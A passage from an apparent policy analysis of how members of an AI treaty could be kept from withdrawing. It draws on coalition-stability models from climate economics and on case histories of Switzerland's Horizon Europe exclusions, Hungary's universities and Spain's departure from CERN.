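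The number of parties also affects this. *Cooperation and Governance in International Trade* (Yarbrough and Yarbrough, 1992) examines unilateral, bilateral, "minilateral" (small-group) and multilateral trade liberalisation. A country that lowers its tariffs unilaterally has no agreement under which it can threaten to raise them again. In a bilateral deal, each government holds access to its own market as a hostage for the other's behaviour, and can withdraw it without asking anyone. Larger groups can threaten a bigger loss, but their members have to agree to impose it, which gives some protection to a state worried that the threat will be used to press unrelated demands.

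### Governments, guesses and uncertain penalties

The stay condition treats a state as a single actor that bears the loss and receives the gain. In practice, universities and AI companies would bear much of the loss, while the gain might go to the armed forces or to a president who wants a national triumph. If the people deciding count only half of the losses that fall on others, a $20.6 billion loss counts as $10.3 billion to them. A government that expects to be out of office soon might also discount future losses more heavily. Using a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 cuts the loss in the starting case to about $11 billion.

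Domestic politics can also make leaving harder. Schelling observes that American negotiators have a firmer position when Congress has fixed their limits by law, because everyone can see that they cannot give way. A member could similarly bind itself by requiring its legislature to approve any withdrawal. Researchers who use the shared cluster would then have time to lobby against it, and a sudden enthusiasm for leaving might pass.

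The other members also have to guess at *b* and *G*. Parisi notes that the party receiving a hostage can find it difficult to learn what it is worth to the giver. A state has reasons to exaggerate how much it needs the benefits, because this makes it look reliable, and reasons to understate it, because apparent need invites demands. Its gain from leaving is even harder to observe, since a government that believes its laboratories are close to a decisive breakthrough is unlikely to announce it.

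Suppose the others think *G* is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 billion to $40 billion. A threatened loss of $20.6 billion would then keep the state in only about 35% of the time. To be sure of keeping it in, they would have to nearly double the yearly benefits, *b*, to $19.4 billion. If *G* were only $15 billion, that would create $25 billion of room for extortion. No choice of *b* rules out both exit and extortion, which is a good reason to pair large benefits with narrow grounds for withdrawing them.

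The last assumption is that the penalty is certain. In Raub's simple model, a cheat forfeits the hostage automatically, but a departing state loses its benefits only if the other members act. If it thinks there is an even chance that they won't, its expected loss in the starting case is $10.3 billion. It might doubt them because, as Schelling explains, cutting off a partner usually hurts both sides, and once the threat has failed to deter the partner, carrying it out achieves nothing further. Both sides then have an interest in avoiding it.

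Schelling's main remedy is to leave as little room for judgement as possible. The act that triggers the penalty should be visible and precisely defined, and outsiders should be able to tell whether the penalty has followed. In his example of how this can fail, the agency running the Marshall Plan, America's aid programme for post-war Europe, announced in 1950 that countries with sound policies would receive more aid and the others less. But it had not settled how much each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked whether it had rewarded or punished anyone, and the announcement was not very believable. An AI treaty would avoid this problem by promising members a fixed number of chip-hours rather than computing time "according to need".

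He also recommends dividing a large threat into small ones. Donors may be reluctant to end a country's aid altogether, but they can credibly threaten to cut a little for each misuse of funds, and the first few cuts show that they will carry out the threat. Computing time is easy to divide, so members could reduce a state's hours for every late report or refused inspection. If the only penalty were a complete cut-off, a state could exceed the training limit by a little more each time and never do anything that seemed to justify it.

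Leaving is a single act, so small penalties work better against cheating than against exit. The treaty could partly get around this by reducing a departing state's computing time each month during the notice period. The state would then lose some of the benefit while it could still change its mind, and it would have less computing power to prepare its departure.

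## Research cooperation as a members-only benefit in models of treaty stability

The stay condition applies to one state and treats the behaviour of the others as fixed. In a treaty with many members, though, a state's gain from leaving depends on how many others stay and comply. Environmental economists have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, because a country that quits an emissions treaty still benefits from the cuts that the others pay for. Some have asked whether countries would stay if leaving also meant losing access to shared research.

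### Why countries leave a treaty that benefits them all

In this literature, a coalition (the group of countries that sign) is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Carraro (1998), in *Beyond Kyoto*, gives an example with six identical countries. Every country benefits from all the emissions cuts but pays only for its own. Members choose the cuts that are best for the group, while an outsider makes only the cuts that serve its own interest.

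If nobody cooperates, each country gets a payoff of 0, and if all six sign, each gets 12.5. But if one of the six leaves, it gets 20, because the other five go on cutting while it saves most of the cost. The five now get 8 each, and any of them could get 12 by leaving as well. The departures stop at three members, where a country gets 2 whether it stays or leaves, because Carraro assumes that an indifferent country stays.

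When a country leaves, the remaining members cut pollution less, because large cuts are less worthwhile for a smaller group. This punishes the leaver, but only weakly. In a ten-country example from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, each country cuts 400 units of pollution and gets a payoff of 20,000 when all ten are in the treaty. If one leaves, the other nine still cut 360 units each, while the leaver cuts only 40 and gets 32,600. The stable coalition again has three members, and the ten countries' payoffs then total 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. A harsher reaction might keep everyone in, but it would also hurt the remaining members, so nobody would believe the threat.

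The FAO's example uses a model by Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) also modelled the treaty as a game that countries play repeatedly, allowing only punishments that the members would not later agree to drop. With both approaches, he concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

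Stable coalitions do not always have three members. Rubio and Ulph (2006) point out in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* that stable coalitions in Barrett's simulations ranged from two countries to all of them when the signatories moved first. But Hoel and de Zeeuw (2007) describe the usual finding as rather grim, since large coalitions are stable mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating. An AI treaty could probably keep all its members if it required almost nothing of them.

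### Adding research that only members share

Economists call a members-only benefit a club good. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, proposed tying one to an emissions treaty. In their model, an emissions agreement on its own benefits everyone but is unstable, while a research agreement is beneficial and stable. Giving countries access to the research only if they also cut emissions can stabilize the emissions agreement.

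Research can be added to Carraro's six-country example, which contains none. Suppose each member's research is worth 1.6 to every other member and nothing to outsiders. In a treaty of six, each country then gets 8 from the other five on top of its 12.5, or 20.5 in total. A country that leaves still gets 20, so all six stay.

| Members before anyone leaves | Stay, no shared research | Leave, no shared research | Stay, with shared research | Leave, if outsiders get half the value of the research |
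|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 20 | 20.5 | 24 |

The research has to be very valuable to hold all six countries in the treaty. It must be worth at least 7.5 to each, which is 60% of what each gains from the emissions treaty itself. In the FAO's ten-country example, the figure is 12,600, or 78% of the gain from full cooperation. For *N* countries, the required share in this model is (*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1), so in a very large treaty the members-only benefit would need to be worth almost as much as the gain from full cooperation.

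Carraro and Siniscalco give a numerical example in which a treaty that includes every country is stable. It comes from the 1997 version of their model, which Rubio (2015) describes in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*. Members share research and avoid duplicating it, but each sets its own research budget. However, Carraro and Siniscalco assumed that outsiders learn nothing from the members' research, and they did not calculate how much better off the treaty made everyone.

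### How much knowledge reaches outsiders

The last column of the table drops the assumption that outsiders learn nothing. If half the value of the research spills over to them, a country that leaves the treaty of six gets 24, compared with 20.5 for staying, and the stable coalition shrinks to four. If everything spilled over, it would shrink to three, the same size as with no shared research. The part that does not spill over has the same role as the recoverable share, *r*, in the stay condition. Halving it doubles the research that members need to share to keep everyone in.

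Rubio thinks some spillover is inevitable. In his own model, countries cooperate only on research, and enough research gives them a breakthrough technology that eliminates emissions. Members get the full benefit of each other's work, while an outsider gets only a fraction, γ, so its effective research is its own investment plus γ times everyone else's.

Suppose ten members each invest one unit and each benefits from all ten. If γ is 0.2, a country that leaves gets 1.8 units from the other nine and must invest 8.2 itself to get the same benefit. Rubio assumes that the cost of research rises with the square of the investment, so the country would spend about 67 times as much as before. If γ is 0.8, it would have to invest only 2.8 units, which would cost about eight times as much as before. Rubio finds that a treaty with every country in it is stable if spillovers are fairly small and climate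 damage is severe enough to justify the breakthrough. The second condition is encouraging because countries most need to cooperate when the damage is severe.

Other results are mixed. *Environmental agreements, research and technological spillovers* (Eichner and Kollenbach, 2022) finds that joint decisions on research and transfers of technology between members can each enlarge the stable coalition. Rubio's survey lists some simulations that support the idea and others with more pessimistic results. It also reports that Barrett (2006) studied a pair of agreements, one to develop a breakthrough technology and one to adopt it, and found that they could attract more members only where they did not make every country much better off.

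The kind of research also matters. Lessmann and Edenhofer (2011), in *Research cooperation and international standards in a model of coalition stability*, compared research that makes the economy more productive with research that makes emissions cuts cheaper. In their model, governments divide output among consumption, ordinary investment and both kinds of research, and emissions cause damage that reduces everyone's output. Members learn more from each other than outsiders do. In conference slides on the model, Lessmann and Edenhofer report that cooperation on either kind of research can bring in every country, but that productivity research is the stronger incentive.

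They explain this by comparing what a country gets inside the coalition with what it gets outside. Sharing productivity research raises only the payoff inside. Sharing research that makes it cheaper to cut emissions raises both payoffs, because members then cut more and outsiders enjoy the better climate even without access to the research.

Like research on emissions cuts, safety research under an AI treaty would probably benefit states outside the treaty too. If members use it to prevent a serious accident, a state that has left is also safer, even if members never share the research with it. Access to better models or more compute would be a stronger reason to stay, since the gains go mostly to the states that have it. But the benefits most likely to keep members in a treaty meant to slow AI development are also the ones most likely to speed that development up. Sharing computing time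 for medicine or weather forecasting might avoid some of this problem.

### Whether members want to keep a state out

The examples so far have assumed that a state which leaves will lose access to the research. Lessmann and Edenhofer find that this threat is credible only for productivity research. Members benefit when an outsider uses their research to cut its emissions, so they have little reason to withhold it.

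In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States was withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets for industrialised countries. *Back to Kyoto?* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002) simulates an offer by the European Union, Japan and Russia to share research with the United States only if it met its Kyoto target. The simulation covers six regions, and research raises their output and lowers emissions per unit of output. A parameter, β, measures how much extra knowledge members get from each other.

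At the lower values of β the offer fails, because the United States does better with neither the target nor the research. From 0.66 upwards, it should accept. At that value, the American payoffs up to 2050, measured in discounted consumption, are as follows:

| Outcome for the United States | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Shares research but ignores the target | 22.637 |
| Meets the target and shares research | 22.543 |
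| Neither, and nobody shares research | 22.526 |
| Ignores the target while the others share research without it | 22.364 |

The United States would thus rather meet the target than be shut out of joint research, but its partners would rather keep sharing research with it even if it doesn't. Over the same period, the European Union gets 27.931 if it excludes the United States and 27.976 if it keeps sharing research with a United States that ignores Kyoto. Up to 2050, all three partners prefer exclusion at no tested value of β. They gain more from American research than the United States gains from theirs, and more than they gain from the American emissions cuts. An American government that understood this could ignore the target and expect to keep its access to the research.

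These differences are small, at most about 1.2% of consumption, and some of the payoffs fluctuate as β rises, so the 0.66 threshold is only a rough guide. The assumptions also favoured the offer, because Buchner and colleagues left out emissions permit trading, which would have made the targets cheaper to meet and the research less valuable. The threat failed for a more general reason, which is that the state whose departure does most harm may also be the one whose research the others most need. The United States could easily be in that position in an AI treaty that included joint research.

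Members can also have the opposite motive, to keep other countries out. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, point out that companies in a research coalition have lower costs than their competitors outside it, but lose this advantage once everyone has joined. The existing members may therefore prefer a smaller coalition than the one that would be stable. This leaves three sets of countries: members, countries that want to join but can't, and countries that prefer to stay out. The members' motive to exclude makes the threat to cut off a member believable, but they may also use it against states that have done nothing wrong, much like the supplier in Williamson's model who contrives a cancellation. Carraro adds that countries may disagree about whom to leave out, and that in some cases no stable agreement is possible.

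So a treaty needs members who are willing to exclude a state that breaks the rules and equally willing to admit one that keeps them. Commercial rivalry makes members more willing to exclude a state that breaks the rules, but also less willing to admit one that complies.

Members could also drop the limits and cooperate only on research. Buchner and colleagues found that such an agreement was stable whenever β was at least 0.2. But emissions were about 13% higher in 2010, and almost 50% higher in 2050, than if the European Union, Japan and Russia had met their Kyoto targets without the United States, because research increased output by more than it reduced emissions per unit of output. An AI club that shared compute and models without limiting their use might well be popular for the same reason, and it would probably speed up the development that a treaty is meant to control.

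### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A country that leaves an emissions treaty saves some money each year and can rejoin later, after a few years of extra damage. A state that leaves an AI treaty might gain a military or commercial lead that lasts even after the others respond. Suppose such a lead were worth another 20 to a state that leaves the six-country treaty. Each member's research would then have to be worth 5.5 to every other member to keep that state in, more than three times the 1.6 needed before.

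Outsiders may also undo what the members achieve. Carraro gives a second version of the six-country example, in which outsiders pollute more when members pollute less. No agreement is stable in this version, not even one between two countries. To keep all six countries in, a members-only benefit would have to be worth more than three times what each country gains from the treaty, compared with 60% of that gain in the first version. AI could resemble the second version. If members slowed their AI development, their customers and engineers might move to companies in states outside the treaty, giving those states more money and talent to develop AI faster.

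These models usually assume that when one member leaves, the rest stay, which makes leaving more attractive than it would probably be under an AI treaty. Carraro and Siniscalco also discuss the alternative assumption that the whole coalition collapses. In the first six-country example, a leaver would then get 0 instead of 20, and all six would stay even without shared research. The assumption of collapse seems closer to the truth for a treaty between the United States and China, since neither would be likely to keep its AI limits for long after the other had dropped them. A government thinking of leaving would have to compare membership with a renewed race, which should deter a state that fears losing the race much more than one that expects to win it.

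## Switzerland's exclusion from Horizon Europe and Erasmus

In the Kyoto simulation, the United States' partners preferred sharing research with it to excluding it, so their threat to exclude it was not credible. The European Union has faced a similar choice over Switzerland, whose researchers often won more European Research Council (ERC) grants than those of any country except Britain, Germany and France. The EU still excluded them in 2014 and again in 2021. Switzerland had not withdrawn from a programme either time, but the EU used research access as leverage, with rather different demands each time.

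### The immigration vote of 2014

In February 2014, Swiss voters narrowly approved an initiative to restrict immigration from the EU. The Swiss government then declined to sign a protocol extending free movement to citizens of Croatia, which had joined the EU the year before. The EU responded by refusing to let Switzerland associate to Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020 (Dixon, 2025, *Is the European horizon now clear for Swiss researchers?*). To rejoin, Switzerland had to accept the protocol.

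The exclusion soon became partial. From September 2014, Swiss researchers could again compete for ERC grants, which go to individual scientists and their teams. In most applied and industrial projects, they took part as researchers from a non-associated country, and their own government paid their share. Under the agreement, Switzerland would become fully associated if it ratified the Croatian protocol by February 2017, and would lose even its partial status if it didn't.

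In December 2016, the Swiss parliament passed a law that gave local jobseekers early access to some vacancies but set no immigration quotas. The government ratified the protocol the same month, and Switzerland gained full association in January 2017.

Switzerland probably decided against quotas more to protect its access to the EU market than its access to EU research. The free movement agreement is one of seven that Switzerland and the EU signed in 1999, on subjects including trade barriers, farm products and transport. Ending one ends them all, so quotas would have put all seven at risk. In 2015 the Federal Supreme Court added a legal obstacle by giving the free movement agreement priority over conflicting Swiss law. Domestic politics also mattered, since most of the large parties had opposed the initiative and were happy to implement it weakly.

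However, it was the research agreement that required Switzerland to ratify the Croatian protocol by February 2017, so exclusion plausibly explains the timing of the ratification and perhaps the ratification itself. The concession was also fairly small, because Croatia has only about four million people. In terms of the stay condition, Switzerland had little to gain by refusing to ratify, so a moderate loss could outweigh that gain.

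### The framework agreement and the return in instalments

In 2021 the EU was asking for much more. It wanted a framework agreement that would require Switzerland to keep adopting new EU law in the areas where it takes part in the single market, and to accept a common procedure for settling disputes. The Swiss government broke off the talks that May. Switzerland had already been excluded once and could expect to be excluded again, so the prospect of losing research access was not enough to keep it in the talks.

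This time the EU closed the ERC's calls to Swiss researchers altogether, along with the Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme for early-career scientists and research networks. Swiss institutions could still join many collaborative projects if their own government paid, but they could not lead them. Switzerland also lost its part in ITER, the international fusion project.

Switzerland regained access in stages as it negotiated a new package of agreements with the EU. The dates below come from *Horizon Europe once again open to Swiss researchers* (2025), by the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), and *Status update* (2025), by SERI, the Swiss government's research office.

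| Date | State of the talks | What the EU reopened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Negotiations begin | ERC grants for senior researchers |
| July 2024 | Negotiations continue | Other main ERC grants for 2025 |
| January 2025 | The two sides have settled the substance | Almost all Horizon Europe calls, including the right to lead projects |
| April 2025 | Negotiators have initialled the programmes agreement | Strategic fields, including AI and quantum technology |
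| 10 November 2025 | The two sides sign the programmes agreement | Full association, backdated to 1 January 2025 |

The EU divided a reward into stages, much as Schelling recommended dividing a large threat into small ones. Swiss negotiators could see that progress restored some of their access, and the EU could have stopped at any stage. The EU withheld access to strategic fields until the European Commission had assessed them separately. Members of an AI treaty would presumably treat its most valuable benefits similarly, making them harder for a returning state to recover than ordinary research grants.

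Switzerland made substantial concessions in return. SERI's *Association to the 2021–2027 Horizon Package* lists dynamic adoption of EU law, a dispute-settlement procedure, rules on state aid and a regular, legally binding Swiss payment among the new package's contents. Switzerland had walked away from the first two in 2021. But the EU also made concessions, with exemptions from its immigration rules and provisions to protect Swiss wages, so the final package did more than add research access to the old agreement.

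Exclusion from research can explain only part of Switzerland's second concession. The EU is Switzerland's largest trading partner and had declined to update some of the existing market-access agreements while the framework talks were stalled. Swiss makers of medical devices lost easy access to the EU market the month the talks collapsed. The new package also covers electricity and food safety, where Switzerland had its own reasons to want a deal. Court rulings seem to have had little to do with the second concession.

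The timing is also weak evidence that research access drove the settlement. More than three years passed between the exclusion and the settlement, which is a long time if research mattered most. For much of this period, a dispute with the EU over trade rules for Northern Ireland also kept Britain out of Horizon Europe. Britain agreed to rejoin in 2023, after the two sides had settled that dispute, but it is unlikely to have compromised over Northern Ireland mainly to get research grants.

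The best evidence that research mattered is the order of signing. Swissinfo's *Switzerland provisionally signs agreement on EU programmes* (2025) reports that Switzerland and the EU put the programmes agreement ahead of the rest so that they could sign it that year. Swiss universities had campaigned hard for an early return to the programmes, and getting it gave them a reason to defend the whole package at home. Research access probably helped build support for the deal and speed it up, but trade did more to make the Swiss government want one.

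### What Switzerland could and could not replace

The Swiss government began paying for substitutes soon after the 2021 exclusion. SERI's *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research and innovation* (2025) puts the replacement measures for 2021 to 2024 at CHF 2,651 million, or about CHF 660 million a year. Of this, CHF 1,822 million was for Swiss partners in the European projects still open to them. The other CHF 829 million went to replacing the closed parts of the programme, including through national versions of the ERC grants.

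Switzerland also has to pay for association, at around CHF 600 million according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland successfully returns to Horizon Europe science programme*. If this is the contribution for 2025, as it appears to be, exclusion cost the Swiss budget about as much as membership. The yearly benefit in the stay condition is net of dues, so Switzerland had very little to lose financially.

Swiss participation in European projects also held up fairly well. Swiss institutions took part 2,269 times in projects from the 2021–2024 calls, with CHF 1,606 million in committed funding. SERI's *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research and innovation* (2024) reported 1,144 participations and CHF 564 million as of October 2023. Part of the increase may come from older projects whose contracts were signed late.

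The totals are a poor guide to the kind of participation that survived. Small and medium-sized companies took part 534 times and the ETH Domain, which includes the two federal technical universities, 497 times. But the universities could not get many of the grants they valued most. Swiss institutions also had no right to coordinate EU-funded projects, and the totals count junior partners and leaders alike. Laure Ognois, the SNSF's head of international affairs, told Dixon that leading a project "puts you at another level".

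One of those technical universities, EPFL in Lausanne, compared its position in 2022 with its average under Horizon 2020. Its funding from collaborative projects was stable, but its researchers were invited to join 20% fewer such projects and 64% fewer Marie Skłodowska-Curie networks. Funding follows invitations with a delay, so EPFL expected that its income might not be affected until 2023. The University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Western Switzerland had trouble attracting newcomers to the national scheme for collaborative projects. Only 10% of its applicants had never received Horizon funding, compared with an average of 30% under Horizon 2020. These figures come from single institutions, but they suggest that exclusion harmed new partnerships more than existing ones.

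The national grants also lacked the prestige of the European ones. An ERC grant is prestigious partly because the winner has beaten applicants from all over Europe, and no Swiss competition could offer that, however much money it awarded. The SNSF acknowledged that its grants could not fully replace the European calls.

The number of researchers who left Switzerland, or never came, is much less certain. Luciana Vaccaro, president of the universities' association, had heard of ERC grant-holders who went elsewhere because moving to Switzerland would have meant giving up their grants, but she said that "when people don't come, you don't have the statistics". The evidence on companies is a little more concrete. Ligentec, a quantum technology company that came out of EPFL, moved some of its research and development to France in 2022, partly because of the exclusion. ID Quantique opened a branch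 in Austria to keep its access to EU programmes. Nearly all these accounts come from institutions that were campaigning to get back in, so they may not be typical.

Swiss researchers recovered quickly, winning 80 ERC grants worth about €160 million in the first year after their return. Vaccaro expected no long-term damage from two exclusions, although she feared that a third would give Switzerland a reputation for instability.

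The SNSF is also continuing its Starting Grants as a permanent programme, although they began partly as a replacement for an ERC scheme. If the EU excluded Switzerland again, at least one substitute would already be running, so replacing the lost programmes would take less time and the threat of exclusion would be a little weaker. But substitute funding can run short. By June 2025 the Swiss government expected requests for direct funding to exceed the money available, and it had to add CHF 75 million and rank the pending requests.

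A rich state that lost its share of a treaty's compute could likewise pay for its own, if it could buy the chips. It would have more trouble replacing a joint laboratory, whose value depends on who else works there.

### Why Erasmus was easier to do without

The EU broke off talks on Switzerland joining Erasmus+, its exchange programme for students and trainees, after the 2014 immigration vote. Switzerland had taken part in the programme's predecessor. The Swiss government set up its own scheme, the Swiss-European Mobility Programme, which pays for Swiss students to go to European universities and for students from those universities to come to Switzerland. Swiss universities have to arrange exchanges with their partners directly, which is more work than using a common European system.

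When Switzerland regained full association to Horizon 2020 in 2017, it stayed outside Erasmus+ and kept the national scheme. The Croatian protocol was no longer an obstacle, so the reason must partly have been that the government did not think Erasmus+ was worth its price. Switzerland could find money and willing partner universities for student exchanges without the EU, but ERC grants are awarded through a European competition, which it could not run alone.

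The 2025 agreement lets Switzerland join Erasmus+ from 2027, and the upper house had approved the funding by 1 October 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate approves Erasmus+ funding and sends EU treaty to House* (2026). The Swiss government has turned down other EU programmes, such as Copernicus, which observes the Earth from space. Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026) records the European Parliament's "deep regret" over that decision. Switzerland evidently wanted Horizon much more than Copernicus.

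### A benefit that depends on a popular vote

The two sides signed the programmes agreement early, but it will take full effect only if both ratify the wider package it belongs to. Until then they are applying it provisionally, so Switzerland has the benefit before it has completed the concession. This weakens the EU's position a little. But Swiss voters will now be deciding whether to risk losing something their universities are using, which may well persuade them more than a promise of future access would.

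If the package fails, the programmes agreement cannot take full effect. SERI's updates set out no procedure for that case. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention, a state ends provisional application by telling the other parties that it does not intend to join, and the Swiss government might have little choice but to do so after losing a referendum. The EU might also decide that Switzerland had not met its commitments. Either way, researchers with grants would probably keep them for a while. According to the University of Bern's *EU Framework Programmes* (2025), projects already running when Switzerland returned in 2025 kept their original funders until they ended. The same rule would make sense for a departure.

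The question could be less urgent because the present association covers programmes that end in 2027, and Dixon reported that the referendum might not take place until 2028. A defeat that late would mostly affect the next research programme, and the EU could exclude Switzerland for a third time simply by not renewing its association.

On 14 June 2026 Swiss voters rejected an initiative that could have upset the arrangement. It would have capped the population at ten million by 2050, and 55% voted against it (Jaberg, Turuban and Romy, 2026, *Six takeaways from Switzerland's population cap vote*). The initiative, proposed by the Swiss People's Party, would have required the government to act, including by limiting immigration. *Swiss voters reject proposal to cap population at 10m* (Revill and Graham, 2026) describes fears among businesses that it could end free movement with the EU. A 2014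 vote on a similar subject had gone the other way, before the country's two exclusions. Business worries about labour explain the change at least as well as any lesson voters drew from those exclusions, and the research programmes were not on the ballot.

Switzerland's upper house backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 in September 2026, then toughened its rules on referendums and immigration. The European Parliament approved it by 584 votes to 13 on 25 November, though all 27 member states still have to agree. The Swiss lower house has set aside six days to debate it in a session that runs until 18 December.

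A Swiss referendum on the package of EU deals is widely regarded as inevitable. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) describes a dispute between two committees of the lower house over its form. One voted 14–11 for a mandatory referendum, which would require a majority of both voters and cantons. The other voted 15–10 for an optional one, which 50,000 voters or eight cantons could demand and a simple majority of voters would decide. In a mandatory referendum, the package could win the popular vote and still fail. Research access will have very little influence on voters in a canton without a university, but that canton would count as much as Zurich or Geneva, or half as much if it is one of the six with half a vote.

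### Hungary's foundation-run universities

The EU has also withheld research access from one of its own members, Hungary. In December 2022 it froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's regional funding over concerns about the rule of law, and it stopped new research and exchange grants to universities run by foundations because of how they were governed. *Lannert Judit* (Bódog, 2026) counts 21 universities that lost access to Erasmus. Viktor Orbán's government did not make the changes needed to lift the restrictions. Péter Magyar's government, elected in April 2026, says it has amended more than 100 pieces of legislation. On 13 October the member states released €4.2 billion and lifted the restrictions on the universities, which could be back in Horizon Europe and Erasmus by spring 2027, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). The loss of research access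 can't explain much of this reform, since the EU was withholding far more money for other purposes and the reforms came only with a new government. Swiss universities had enough influence to get their agreement signed first, but Orbán's government chose not to end the restrictions, and Hungarian students and researchers bore the loss for more than three years.

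## Leaving CERN: Spain, Austria and Russia

Spain, unlike Switzerland and Hungary, chose to leave a research programme. It withdrew from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, at the end of 1968 and returned 14 years later. Yugoslavia had left in 1961 and never rejoined (Banks, 2009, *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out*). Austria's science minister announced a withdrawal in 2009, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks. Russia was never a member, and CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024, so the Russian case shows how a host removes a partner rather than why a state leaves.

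### What members share and how they may leave

CERN's members pay jointly for particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Each member has one vote on the Council, which approves the research programme and the budget. According to CERN's *Partnerships*, purchasing rules also give members' industries a balanced share of contracts. Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. A state that leaves therefore keeps access to the results, but it loses its vote, its claim to contracts and its secure place in the experiments.

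Under Article VII, members contribute in proportion to national income, on a scale that the Council resets every three years. The Council can cap a member's share, or lower it for special circumstances such as a low income per head. A state that joins late also pays towards equipment the others have already bought, which reduces their contributions. The Convention provides no refund to a state that leaves. If CERN closes, any surplus goes to the states that are members at the time (Article XIV), so a former member recovers none of what it paid towards the machines. Those payments therefore act as a pledge that a state forfeits by leaving.

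Under Article XII, a member withdraws by giving written notice, and its membership ends at the close of the following calendar year, which is also the financial year. Withdrawal therefore takes between one and two years, depending on when the member gives notice. The Article allows withdrawal once the Convention has been in force for seven years. That period ended for all members in 1961, so they are not bound by the seven-year funding commitment that Petropoulos and colleagues describe. Article III has a more useful lock-in. It lets the Council set a minimum period of participation in a particular programme, together with a spending limit, and a member cannot leave until that period is over. The drafters of an AI treaty could do the same for the years in which members are paying for a new data centre.

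The Convention also sets penalties for members that stay but don't comply. A member loses its vote when its unpaid contributions exceed the total it owes for the current and previous year (Article V). Two-thirds of all members can remove a state that fails to fulfil its obligations under the Convention (Article XIII). Those obligations are mostly about money and cooperation, so the Council probably couldn't use Article XIII against a member that invaded its neighbour.

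### Why Spain left

Spain joined CERN on 1 January 1961, according to CERN's *Spain joins*. A notice in the country's official gazette, Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Instrumento de adhesión de 3 de noviembre de 1983 de España* (1984), gives 6 June 1962 as the date it became a party to the Convention. Gámez Pérez, in *El Grupo Interuniversitario de Física Teórica (GIFT)*, a history of Spanish theoretical physics, concludes that Franco's government joined mainly for political reasons, since it wanted to end Spain's isolation and was glad to enter almost any international body. Spain's nuclear energy board, the JEN, had also pressed for membership and paid the contributions from its own budget.

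Those contributions soon became a problem:

| Year | Spain's contribution (CHF million) | Reduction granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 2.82 | None |
| 1963 | 3.11 | None |
| 1964 | 1.80 | 50% |
| 1965 | 2.90 | 35% |
| 1966 | 5.88 | 20% |
| 1967 | 8.41 | 20% |
| 1968 | 9.62 | 20% |

Spain's contribution rose after 1964 partly because its discount shrank, but even the undiscounted amount more than tripled, from CHF 3.6 million to about CHF 12 million. Spain's economy was growing fast, which raised its share, and CERN's budget was growing too. A devaluation of the peseta further increased the cost in pesetas. The government expected to pay 330 million pesetas in 1969, up from 185 million the year before, because CERN was planning a much larger accelerator.

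The JEN hoped to bring that accelerator to El Escorial, near Madrid. The finance ministry thought the project too expensive and wanted to leave CERN regardless of the bid's outcome. In 1967 a committee of several ministries recommended staying if Spain won the accelerator and leaving if it didn't. Gámez Pérez considers this a poor strategy, and rival candidates such as Italy used it against the Spanish bid. Aguilar-Benitez (2023), a physicist who lived through the episode, says in his talk *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* that the site did not make the shortlist, and he suspects that the failed bid was partly an excuse for leaving.

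In the summer of 1968 Spain asked for a 50% reduction in its contribution for five years, and said it would otherwise leave at the end of the year. Council minutes in CERN's *Spain quits* record letters of notice from August and October, then a request to suspend the notice while the government looked for a way to stay. Spain's membership remained unsettled for the first five months of 1969, until it confirmed on 2 June that it had left with effect from 31 December 1968. Under the present Article XII, notice given in 1968 would have run until the end of 1969. Spain left a year sooner, either because the rule was different before the Convention's 1971 amendments or because the Council did not enforce it.

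Spain would have needed many years to build anything comparable to CERN's accelerators, but that did little to keep it in the organization, because the finance ministry evidently thought the yearly benefit, net of dues, was close to zero or negative. The ministry had some grounds for this. In 1967, apart from students and fellowship holders, no group of Spanish researchers was working at the laboratory, and no Spanish physicist there had as much as four years' experience. Spanish companies won few contracts. Gámez Pérez blames the government, which had not funded the laboratories at home that would have let Spain use its membership. Francisco Ynduráin, one of the physicists he cites, says Spain refused even to remain as an observer, which would have cost nothing.

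### What Spanish physicists kept

Spanish theorists lost little when Spain left CERN, because they did not need an accelerator. Their number in high-energy physics had grown tenfold during the years of membership, and in 1968 they founded a network across the universities that ran until 1995.

The experimental groups suffered much more. Antoni Lloret, who led the JEN's group, went to Strasbourg, and some doctoral students at CERN stayed abroad. In 1970 the JEN merged most of the Valencia group into its own in Madrid, which continued to analyse photographs of particle tracks taken at CERN. Aguilar-Benitez credits the group's survival largely to Lucien Montanet, a physicist at CERN. In 1973 a CERN committee approved an experiment proposed by the Madrid group using CERN's two-metre bubble chamber, although Spain had left more than four years earlier and was paying nothing towards the laboratory.

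CERN's scientists did not want to shut out their colleagues, so the recoverable share, *r*, was well below one. By 1981 Spain was producing between 1% and 4% of the world's papers in high-energy physics, about the same as Canada or Israel, according to figures Gámez Pérez takes from the historian Helge Kragh. It's hard to say how much better Spain would have done as a member. But the staff who run an AI treaty's shared cluster might well make similar exceptions for former colleagues, unless the rules forbid it.

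### The price of coming back

Spain applied to rejoin CERN in February 1982. Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) notes that the budget increases which had driven Spain away were over, since CERN planned to keep its budget flat in real terms for the next four years. Spanish physicists, led by Juan Antonio Rubio of the JEN, had also been working on a return since at least 1981.

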